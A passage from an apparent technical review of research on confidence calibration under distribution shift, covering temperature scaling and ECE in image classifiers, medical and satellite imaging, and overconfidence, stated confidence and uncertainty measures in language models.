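Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three established networks (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) and three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). The newer networks were more accurate on ImageNet but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. The newer networks were right more often than their confidence implied. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence using a single number, reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

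The two groups also responded differently to distribution shift. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs gathered by the original ImageNet procedure, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the established ones. As nineteen kinds of artificial image damage grew more severe, ECE rose for the established networks and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them, the established networks became much worse calibrated while the newer ones changed little.

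Minderer and colleagues found that, in one family of networks, more accurate models had a higher or lower ECE depending on how many groups they sorted the predictions into. Hekler and colleagues repeated their ImageNet analysis with 15, 25 and 50 groups and got the same pattern each time.

### Why a cautious start makes shift look harmless

ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence the same, so a network's ECE can improve as it moves from underconfidence towards overconfidence. In the invented example below, two networks have the same accuracy and lose the same amount of confidence at each step. Within each row, a network is equally confident about every picture, so its ECE is the absolute difference between its confidence and its accuracy.

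| Pictures | Accuracy | Confidence, network A | Gap, network A | Confidence, network B | Gap, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.86 | 0.90 | +0.04 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| Mild shift | 0.70 | 0.82 | +0.12 | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| Strong shift | 0.50 | 0.72 | +0.22 | 0.58 | +0.08 |

Under mild shift, both networks lose 16 points of accuracy but only 8 points of confidence. Network A's ECE triples, while network B's falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Someone who looked only at ECE might conclude that the shift had made network B more reliable.

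Hekler and colleagues found that the newer networks also moved less towards overconfidence than the established ones, so the starting point doesn't explain the whole difference. They found that ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift.

Recalibrating an underconfident network on familiar pictures removes the benefit of its low confidence under shift. Raising network B's confidence by 0.10 throughout would make its gap zero on familiar pictures, +0.08 under mild shift and +0.18 under strong shift. This effect appeared in EVA, where temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five levels of image damage and by 0.034 at the fifth. Recalibration improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. Even after recalibration, the newer networks had a lower ECE under severe shift than the established ones.

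### Chest X-rays from a second hospital

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two convolutional networks to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays from one hospital system, then tested them on X-rays from another. Both networks were underconfident at the first hospital system, so temperature scaling sharpened their outputs, with fitted temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82. At the second, this scaling changed ECE by no more than 0.006, but it raised the average confidence of wrong predictions in all four combinations of network and condition. The largest increase was from 0.721 to 0.764.

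Sharpening partly explains the increase, since it raises confidence in right and wrong predictions alike. The more informative result is that fitting the temperatures to the first hospital's images led to sharpening, which brought no clear benefit at the second hospital. Zhang and colleagues fitted the temperatures on only 202 images, so the exact values are uncertain.

They also made heat maps of the image areas that influenced the most confident predictions. In 15 of 18 cases where one network, DenseNet, correctly reported a collapsed lung, the map centred on the upper right lung. All eight of its confident false alarms showed the same pattern. The network may have learned where collapsed lungs tended to appear in the first hospital's patients. A shortcut like this can lead a network to assign high probability to a wrong answer, much as a cat-like feature on an aeroplane might in the example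 from Li and colleagues.

### Disagreement over the cause

Hekler and colleagues retrained four of their networks on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin lesion photographs and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets, although each pair included an older design. When the researchers corrupted the skin photographs, ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The same designs had behaved differently on ImageNet, so Hekler and colleagues attribute the robustness there to training, particularly pretraining on vast numbers of similar images.

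Minderer and colleagues thought architecture best explained the differences between model families. They compared versions of one network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. But they used familiar ImageNet images for this comparison, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from pretraining under shift.

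Training methods that discourage high confidence may also contribute. Label smoothing, for example, replaces the target of 1 for the correct label with

1 − λ + λ/C,

where C is the number of labels and λ sets the amount of smoothing. With λ at 0.1 and 1,000 labels, the target is about 0.90. A network that matched this target exactly would be 90% confident even on pictures that it always classified correctly. Hekler and colleagues list regularisation, the family of methods to which label smoothing belongs, among the possible causes of underconfidence. They did not test the causes separately, which would have required training many networks from scratch.

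### Practical guidelines from 420 models

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of mammography scanner, tissue stain or wildlife-camera location. With or without recalibration, models finetuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of data) were better calibrated than models trained from scratch.

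For a single network, they recommend adding unrelated images to the calibration set. They used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, and gave each one a target that spread probability equally over all the labels. These flat targets lead to a higher temperature than the familiar images would alone. Temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent method across the tasks, and did at least as well as a method designed for distribution shift. On several tasks it increased ECE on familiar images, as expected, because a higher temperature lowers confidence on all inputs.

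Developers who don't want to recalibrate can combine label smoothing with a penalty for low entropy during training. Roschewitz and colleagues compared training methods without recalibration, and this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. After recalibration, the choice of training method made no consistent difference.

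Ensembles of three networks improved calibration under every strategy. The recommended order is to scale each network before averaging the results. Scaling the average instead gave lower ECE on familiar images but higher ECE under shift, probably because the fitted temperature reversed some of the reduction in confidence that averaging had produced. Adding texture images often made the ensembles worse.

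A lower ECE isn't always worth a loss of accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two versions of a network when software can withhold uncertain predictions for a fixed penalty. One version had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than the other's, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. That version had the lower total penalty as long as the software withheld no more than 70% of its predictions.

### Satellite images under cloud

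In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each of 16 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. Eight encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. On clear images, the first two groups had almost the same accuracy (0.847 and 0.839) and ECE (0.034 and 0.038). The researchers then added artificial clouds, which covered about a fifth of the picture at the lowest of five strengths and all of it at the highest.

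Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clear images to 0.34 at the third strength and 0.15 at the fifth. The difference between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the expected calibration error (ECE), so the reported figures imply that average confidence was at least 0.80 on clear images, at most about 0.69 at the third strength and at most about 0.65 at the fifth. The outputs flattened, but far too little. When thick cloud hides the whole scene, the correct distribution is close to the label frequencies.

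At the third cloud strength, temperature scaling barely changed the average ECE of the satellite-trained group, from 0.400 to 0.403, and raised that of the group trained on ordinary photographs from 0.241 to 0.251. The effect varied more between individual encoders, with scaling lowering Prithvi's ECE by 0.066 and raising Swin-Tiny's by 0.069. Without scaling, Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE on clear images and the lowest at this cloud strength, as one would expect of a network that started underconfident.

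Averaging five linear classifiers helped only partly, and for Prithvi it increased ECE at the highest strength. All five shared one encoder, which may have limited how much they could disagree. Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a classifier that represents a range of functions consistent with the training data. It roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

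Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions didn't solve the problem either. It improved accuracy on the rest when images were clear, but the gain shrank to almost nothing as the clouds thickened, because many wrong predictions were as confident as the right ones.

The satellite-trained encoders were more overconfident than the others under every kind and strength of damage. Their features also changed less under damage, averaging about 0.82 on a scale where 1 means that the arrangement of the features is unchanged, compared with 0.61 for encoders trained on ordinary photographs. If the features stay much the same, so do the logits and therefore the confidence. In the networks that Kang and colleagues studied, by contrast, features shrank as shift increased. The satellite evidence is only a correlation, though, and the two groups of encoders also differed in architecture, size and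 training method. One encoder, Panopticon, had stable features without being especially overconfident.

### From fixed labels to open-ended text

The classifiers in these studies always output their most probable label, so they make an error only when a wrong label has the highest probability. The studies therefore can't show how often a text generator makes an error by sampling a less probable candidate from a flat distribution.

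Most image datasets also give each picture one correct label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts them with datasets that record how a group of people labelled each picture. If 60% of people call an animal a wolf and 40% call it a husky, a classifier that gives "wolf" a probability of 0.6 matches human opinion, but a dataset that lists only "wolf" would make the same output look underconfident. Open-ended questions often have several correct answers, so a single reference answer can mislead in the same way.

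A written answer is also a sequence of tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, that exact string has a probability of 0.61, but the model might express the same answer in many other ways. We can therefore learn little from an ECE for labels about the model's confidence in a whole answer.

Models that generate text can also state their confidence in words. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares this stated confidence with confidence computed from the output probabilities, using the same predictions about degraded images. In the two small models it covers, the computed confidence predicted errors better. Temperature scaling did not fix the stated confidence, since rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the original scores don't.

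## Calibration of language models under distribution shift

Pretrained language models are often well calibrated on questions like those in their training data. Post-training, which turns them into chatbots, usually makes them overconfident. Corrections fitted on one set of questions tend to work less well on another and sometimes make calibration worse. The measured calibration error also depends on how researchers measure confidence, because a written answer, unlike an image label, has no single obvious probability.

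### Three measures of confidence

Token probability comes directly from the softmax output. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, that exact string has a probability of 0.36. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, here 0.71, so that long answers don't get low scores merely because they are long.

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and measure how often the replies agree. If seven of ten replies mean "Paris", however they are worded, the confidence in Paris is 0.7. Generating ten replies takes ten times as much computation as generating one. Agreement can also be low because the question is ambiguous, or high because the model repeats the same mistake.

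Stated confidence is a figure or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly high". It is available even when a developer keeps the model's output probabilities secret. But the model generates it like any other text, so it need not match those probabilities.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared three measures of confidence on open models that reason at length before answering. The models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and answered questions from two mathematics sets and three general ones. Agreement among 100 samples was the best calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.090, compared with 0.197 for token probability over the whole reply and 0.268 for stated confidence. Agreement was also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones.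 It gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 66% for token probability and 64% for stated confidence.

Token probability did worse, with an ECE of 0.296, when computed from only the tokens of the final answer. This is probably because the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it. If the working ends in "so x = 12", the model will assign "12" a probability near 1 in the final answer, whether or not the working is correct.

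Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability in chatbots of the time. Which measure is better calibrated seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

### From base model to chatbot

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained models to predict the probability that they could answer a question. When the models were trained only on trivia questions from TriviaQA, their predictions were often poorly calibrated on other kinds of question, and mostly too low. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the predicted probabilities were low for every item. Training on more varied questions improved calibration, but the remaining error was mostly overconfidence.

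OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is a standard reference for the claim that post-training damages calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites it as finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer, can "collapse" a model's output distribution. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, or finetuning on example requests and replies, also generally weakened calibration. Calibration suffered most with Alpaca, a dataset of many similar examples, and worsened with longer tuning. Longer pretraining, however, improved calibration.

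Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how calibration changed between the base and chatbot versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and took confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.158 on average from base model to chatbot, although accuracy improved. The increase ranged from 0.05 for the larger Llama model to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma model, whose ECE went from 0.06 to 0.42. The Gemma chatbot answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its ECE was about what it would have been if the model were certain of every answer.

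Most of the increase came from the training. Tuned models were much worse than base models when given the same plain prompt, and formatting the prompt as a chat added only 0.027. The chat format had a larger effect when the researchers asked models how confident they were in a given answer. Models were more confident in an answer that appeared in their own turn than in the same answer from the user, by an average of 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for verbal ratings.

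Base models are not good at stating their confidence either. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and measured the probability of the token "true". For the larger Gemma base model, the expected calibration error was 0.04 with this method and 0.52 when the model stated its confidence as a percentage. After post-training, the errors rose to 0.32 and 0.68.

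### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice letters are a special case, since the whole answer is one token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models are also calibrated over the meanings of free-text answers, even though pretraining scores only tokens. They sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. They ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

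Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones. They answer fewer questions correctly, but their answers vary correspondingly more from sample to sample.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training loss. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to its most likely answer on each of a group of questions, and that answer is right on 60% of them. Lowering this probability to 60% would cut the average loss from about 0.696 to 0.673 nats per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the network to learn. Kalai and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why miscalibration should be small after pretraining.

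The improvement is easy to learn only if the network can predict the distribution of its answers before it generates the first token. To lower the chance of answering "Paris", it has to adjust the probabilities of the opening words of every sentence that leads to that answer. The argument also depends on the cross-entropy loss and covers only questions like those in the training data, so it does not guarantee calibration under distribution shift.

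Reinforcement learning replaces the cross-entropy loss with a reward. Suppose two answers have chances of 0.7 and 0.3 of being right, and a right answer scores one point. A model that samples them in those proportions scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 points on average, while one that always gives the likelier answer scores 0.70. Maximising the reward therefore means putting all the probability on an answer that is right 70% of the time.

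The experiments fit this account. The base version of the open model Mistral 7B and a version finetuned on example replies with cross-entropy were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further with direct preference optimization, which uses a different kind of loss, was much less well calibrated. Chatbots in general tended to be overconfident.

Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning step by step on mathematics problems. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. If six of ten attempts reach the right answer and the other four each reach a different wrong one, the entropy over answers is 1.23 nats. The most common answer is then correct, but a single attempt fails four times in ten. The common account of errors fits this case fairly well, because the distribution is spread out and sampling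 can pick a less likely answer over the correct one.

Even rewording a question can change a post-trained model's answers. *Mapping from Meaning* compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions and found that the chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing. Averaging over paraphrases did little to improve the base model's calibration, which was already good on each paraphrase.

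### Corrections moved to new questions

Zollo and colleagues designed a way to correct confidence scores without labeled answers. They sample two replies to each of several hundred questions, record whether they agree, and fit a rising step function that converts a confidence score into the expected rate of agreement. Once the function is fitted, the model replies once to each new question and the function converts its score. The score can be the ordinary token probability or one learned from the network's internal state.

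The table gives the ECE when the fitting and test questions came from the same set and when they came from different sets. The shifts were between two mathematics sets, among three sets of general questions, and among groups of languages within one mathematics set.

| Measure | Maths, same set | Maths, new set | General, same set | General, new set | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
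| Stated confidence, uncorrected | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.175 |
| Token probability, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Learned score, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

Correcting the token probabilities gave the lowest error of any single-reply method on familiar questions, but did worse than no correction on a new mathematics set. A token probability of 0.9 evidently implies different rates of agreement on the two sets. The learned score degraded less, although it lost most of its advantage on the mathematics set.

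The uncorrected measures hardly change between the paired columns because they involve no fitting. Unfamiliar questions can still affect them. Agreement, for example, was well calibrated in mathematics but had an ECE of about 0.14 on general questions, even with 100 samples.

### Stated confidence trained on mathematics

Moving from mathematics to factual questions is a larger shift. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the models' stated confidence on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

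Their method trains the model to give two probability estimates. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right, and training compares this estimate with whether the answer was correct. Both comparisons use the squared difference, as the Brier score does. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the final estimate. "Swapped" is a version that swaps the two training targets, and "estimate first only" is a simplified version of another method.

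| Model and training | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 0.419 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| 7B, rewarded for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 7B, swapped | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 |
| 30B, before reinforcement learning | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| 30B, rewarded for right answers only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
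| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| 30B, estimate first only | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |

Rewarding only right answers barely changed calibration in mathematics but made it clearly worse on the other three sets. On SimpleQA, the larger model was right about 5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.942, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% on nearly every question.

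Results in mathematics did not predict results elsewhere well. The swapped version of the smaller model had the lowest error on familiar mathematics problems but higher error than CALIBER on all three unfamiliar sets. Finlay and colleagues also chose which stage of training to report by its results on the same mathematics test, which makes every method's mathematics results look better.

The larger model that gave only an early estimate shows how a low ECE can mislead. In mathematics, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (0.508, where chance is 0.5). Its accuracy on the four sets was 0.828, 0.614, 0.621 and 0.049. Its calibration errors are almost exactly what it would get by always stating a confidence of 0.80, a figure close to its success rate on the training problems. This looks like a form of the optimal constant solution, the best prediction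 that ignores the input, and it stays calibrated only while the success rate stays the same.

CALIBER's final confidence figure changed with the answer. On the unfamiliar sets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points after a right answer and fell by 3.6 after a wrong one. These changes were small, and errors on SimpleQA were still large. Models this size also recall far fewer obscure facts than the leading chatbots, so their errors on SimpleQA may not carry over to those chatbots.

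### Finetuned models on new question sets

Temperature scaling has the same weakness in language models as in image classifiers. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on four open chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a mixture of multiple-choice sets that included MMLU and medical questions. They fitted the temperature either on similar questions or on Alpaca, a collection of general requests. They also finetuned the models on Alpaca with their own method, CALM, which raises the entropy of the outputs while requiring the model to keep fitting its training examples.

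| Model | Unaltered | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

The Llama model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.022 with a temperature fitted on similar questions but rose to 0.251 with one fitted on Alpaca, which was worse than using no temperature scaling. If the model was already overconfident, as chatbots usually are, the Alpaca temperature must have sharpened its output probabilities, much as a temperature fitted on one hospital's X-rays did at another hospital. The same switch barely worsened OLMo's calibration, so the harm isn't inevitable.

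CALM did better than the transferred temperature on three of the four models, which suggests that deliberate flattening can help under shift. However, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6% with CALM, and results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs. For free-text answers, Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA, tested on TriviaQA, and measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed. CALM lowered the average ECE from 0.085 to 0.067. Label smoothing reached an ECE of 1.0, the worst possible value, on one model.

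Low accuracy on hard questions can look like an effect of distribution shift. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama 3 8B on several question sets, and tested it on some of those sets after finetuning it on a different one. Comparing these results makes it possible to separate the effect of difficulty from that of shift. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain easier and harder school science questions, and SciQ is another set of science questions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

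| Finetuning method | ARC-Challenge, tuned on it | ARC-Challenge, tuned on ARC-Easy | SciQ, tuned on it | SciQ, tuned on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.172 | 0.183 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Label smoothing | 0.152 | 0.187 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Early-model anchor | 0.036 | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

With ordinary finetuning, the shift raised calibration error by about 0.01 on ARC-Challenge and by less on SciQ. Nearly all of the overconfidence was already present when the tuning and test questions came from the same dataset. The shift mainly made the remedies less effective. Label smoothing lowered the error from 0.065 to 0.038 on ARC-Easy, the tuning dataset, but did no better than ordinary finetuning on ARC-Challenge.

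The best method in the table is Xie and colleagues' own. They noticed that calibration is best early in finetuning and then deteriorates while accuracy improves only slightly, so they freeze a copy of the model at that early point and penalise later versions for moving far from its predictions. On ARC-Challenge, the method kept about two thirds of its advantage over ordinary finetuning after the shift. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions further from school science, its ECE was 0.125, compared with 0.254 for ordinary finetuning.

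### Stated and internal confidence on damaged photographs

Researchers can again increase the shift gradually with models that read images. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* tested two models with about 2 billion parameters on photographs of food, each with four possible names. Damage added to the photographs imitated faults in phone pictures, such as blur, glare, compression and poor light.

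Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition. On clean pictures, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (0.49), while the average probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.92. The token probabilities kept most of this ability when the pictures were mildly or moderately damaged. The other model, SmolVLM, produced a usable confidence figure in only one of five trial attempts, and its token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well and less consistently.

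Neither stated confidence nor token probability indicated the worst failure. On very dark pictures, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, below the 0.25 expected from guessing, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its token probability by only 0.06. Contrary to the common account, the output stayed sharply peaked on pictures the model could no longer interpret. SmolVLM failed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 0.97 to 0.42. Each condition had only about 100 pictures, but drops this large are well beyond sampling error.

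### Answer sets with a promised coverage rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For multiple-choice questions, the method scores each question in a batch with known answers as 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option. With 99 questions and a 90% rate, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.85, the set for each new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, as long as the new scores arise in the same way as the old ones.

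Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, broke that condition by changing the model while keeping the questions the same. They varied the sampling temperature and the numerical precision of the model's weights, both of which operators adjust to save memory or suit a service.

Suppose four options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The set of options with probabilities above 0.15 includes the correct one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.86, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02. The ranking stays the same, but the set no longer includes the correct option.

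Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight small models in four-bit precision at a temperature of 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the answer sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the cut-off came from the same settings. With cut-offs from the other eleven combinations of settings, coverage averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% in the worst case. Coverage fell less on the other datasets, from 91.2% to 82.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 90.1% to 86.3% on a set of encyclopaedia topics. Computing a cut-off for every combination and using the most conservative one restored the target coverage in nearly all cases but made the answer sets larger.

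### Drift in users' prompts

All of these tests use benchmarks. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* instead used real requests from WildChat, a collection of about a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models, mostly between April 2023 and May 2024. It measured the quality of replies, not calibration.

Seegmiller and Preum finetuned three open models on prompts from one period, group of users or region and tested them on prompts from another. For comparison, they finetuned the same models on prompts that matched the test. They used GPT-4o to judge which reply was better. They also scored how similar the two sets of prompts were. Random halves of the data score 0.96, and lower scores mean a larger shift.

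| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The mismatched model lost 73% of comparisons on average. This figure doesn't measure how much worse its replies were, since a reply can lose narrowly. Over time, prompts became longer and more specific about format, and losses grew with the delay between training and test.

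The measured shift doesn't explain the differences between the rows. User groups were slightly more alike than time periods, yet the losses between groups were twice as high. The test design may explain some of this. In the tests over time, the matched model was trained on all the months up to the test, including those used to train the comparison model, so the two shared much of their training data. In the other tests, each model was trained on a separate group or region.

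## Experiments with matched clear and ambiguous questions

Language models often pick one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it confidently, even though they should be uncertain because several answers fit. When a clear question has several correct answers, models spread probability across good answers rather than weak ones. Goloburda and colleagues (2026) studied both effects in *Why Don't You Know?*, using different versions of the same questions.

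### Three versions of each question

The questions come from MAQA, a collection of questions with several correct answers each. GPT-5 rewrote each question in three ways. The first version accepts any of the correct answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The second adds details until only one answer fits. The third, unclear version removes a key detail from the second, so that a model would have to ask what the user means. In an example from the instructions to GPT-5, a question about Dogri, the Indo-Aryan language of the Jammu region, becomes a question about the language of "that region".

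Human annotators checked every question, and the unclear versions needed the most editing. Of 592 drafts, they edited 218 and rejected 26, compared with 67 edited and 28 rejected among the one-answer versions. This left 539 complete triplets.

Because the three versions share a topic, differences in uncertainty should come mostly from the number of correct answers or the missing detail. The matching isn't perfect, since the one-answer versions contain extra clues and an unclear question may still have an obvious reading. Another example in the instructions asks which club was first to win "all three of those tournaments" in UEFA competition. A football fan could guess the tournaments and correctly answer Juventus. The annotators had to use their judgement to check that no reading was much more likely than the others.

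### Scoring the measures of uncertainty

Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 measures of uncertainty on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Some measures use token probabilities, some use agreement among sampled answers, and some combine the two. The remaining measure is the model's stated probability that its answer is right.

They scored each measure by its prediction rejection ratio. A program withholds answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the accuracy of the rest. The ratio compares the area under this accuracy curve with the areas for random and perfect ordering:

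ratio = (area for the measure − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order).

A perfect uncertainty measure scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Suppose four answers, ordered from most to least uncertain, are wrong, right, wrong and right. Withholding the zero, one, two or three most uncertain answers leaves accuracies of 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1, which average 0.667. A perfect order would average 0.792 and a random one 0.500. The measure therefore improves on random order by 0.167 out of a possible 0.292, for a score of about 0.57.

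The table shows four of the measures, averaged over the five models. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the answer, so it measures flattening most directly.

| Measure | One answer | Several answers | One-answer and unclear questions mixed | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
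| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

For an unclear question, only a request for clarification or a refusal counts as correct. Models almost never gave either, so the unclear questions alone had too few correct replies to compare with incorrect ones, and Goloburda and colleagues mixed them with the one-answer questions. To score well on the mixture, an uncertainty measure must assign low uncertainty to right answers and high uncertainty to both wrong answers and replies to unclear questions. On average, all 16 measures did worse both on the mixture and on questions with several answers than on one-answer questions alone.

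### Several correct answers look like ignorance

If N answers are equally good and a model divides its probability evenly among them, each has probability p = 1/N. A common uncertainty score for an answer is −log p, which here equals log N. With four good answers, the score is the same as for a model that guesses evenly among four candidates, only one of which is right. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the correct answers differ in meaning.

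According to Goloburda and colleagues, the MAQA paper reports direct evidence of this dilution. The probability of the top answer fell as the number of valid answers rose, while the total probability of all valid answers stayed about the same.

This kind of flattening does not necessarily cause errors. The three smaller models were more accurate on questions with several answers than on the one-answer versions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 76.3% on questions with several answers and 68.6% on those with one. GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate on questions with several answers (91.8%) than on those with one (94.8%).

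The effect on the uncertainty measures also varied. On questions with several valid answers, 4 of the 16 measures scored slightly higher for Llama 3.1 8B, and 7 did for Qwen 2.5 14B. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned only one valid answer and repeat it, while a larger model has learned several and spreads its probability over them. Llama 3.3 70B fits this explanation, since its score for semantic entropy fell from 0.743 to 0.237. But Gemma 3 12B, which is smaller than Qwen 2.5 14B, did worse on every measure.

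### Confident replies to unclear questions

The five models asked for clarification or declined to answer in only 23 of 2,695 replies to unclear questions. Three of them, including GPT-4.1, never did. But the prompt told them to reply in one short sentence and provide only the answer, which discourages follow-up questions, so we can't infer from this low rate how often chatbots ask for clarification in normal use.

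The models may still be able to recognise the ambiguity. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Su and Cardie which found that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked directly, but otherwise just answer it.

Goloburda and colleagues conclude that ambiguity "deflates" uncertainty, meaning that replies to unclear questions had lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers to other questions. A model that commits to one reading can produce the same answer in every sample, so both its token probabilities and the agreement among its samples suggest confidence. The lower scores are good evidence that the models were overconfident, but they don't show that removing a detail from a question lowers its uncertainty. Showing that would require comparing each unclear question with its own clear version.

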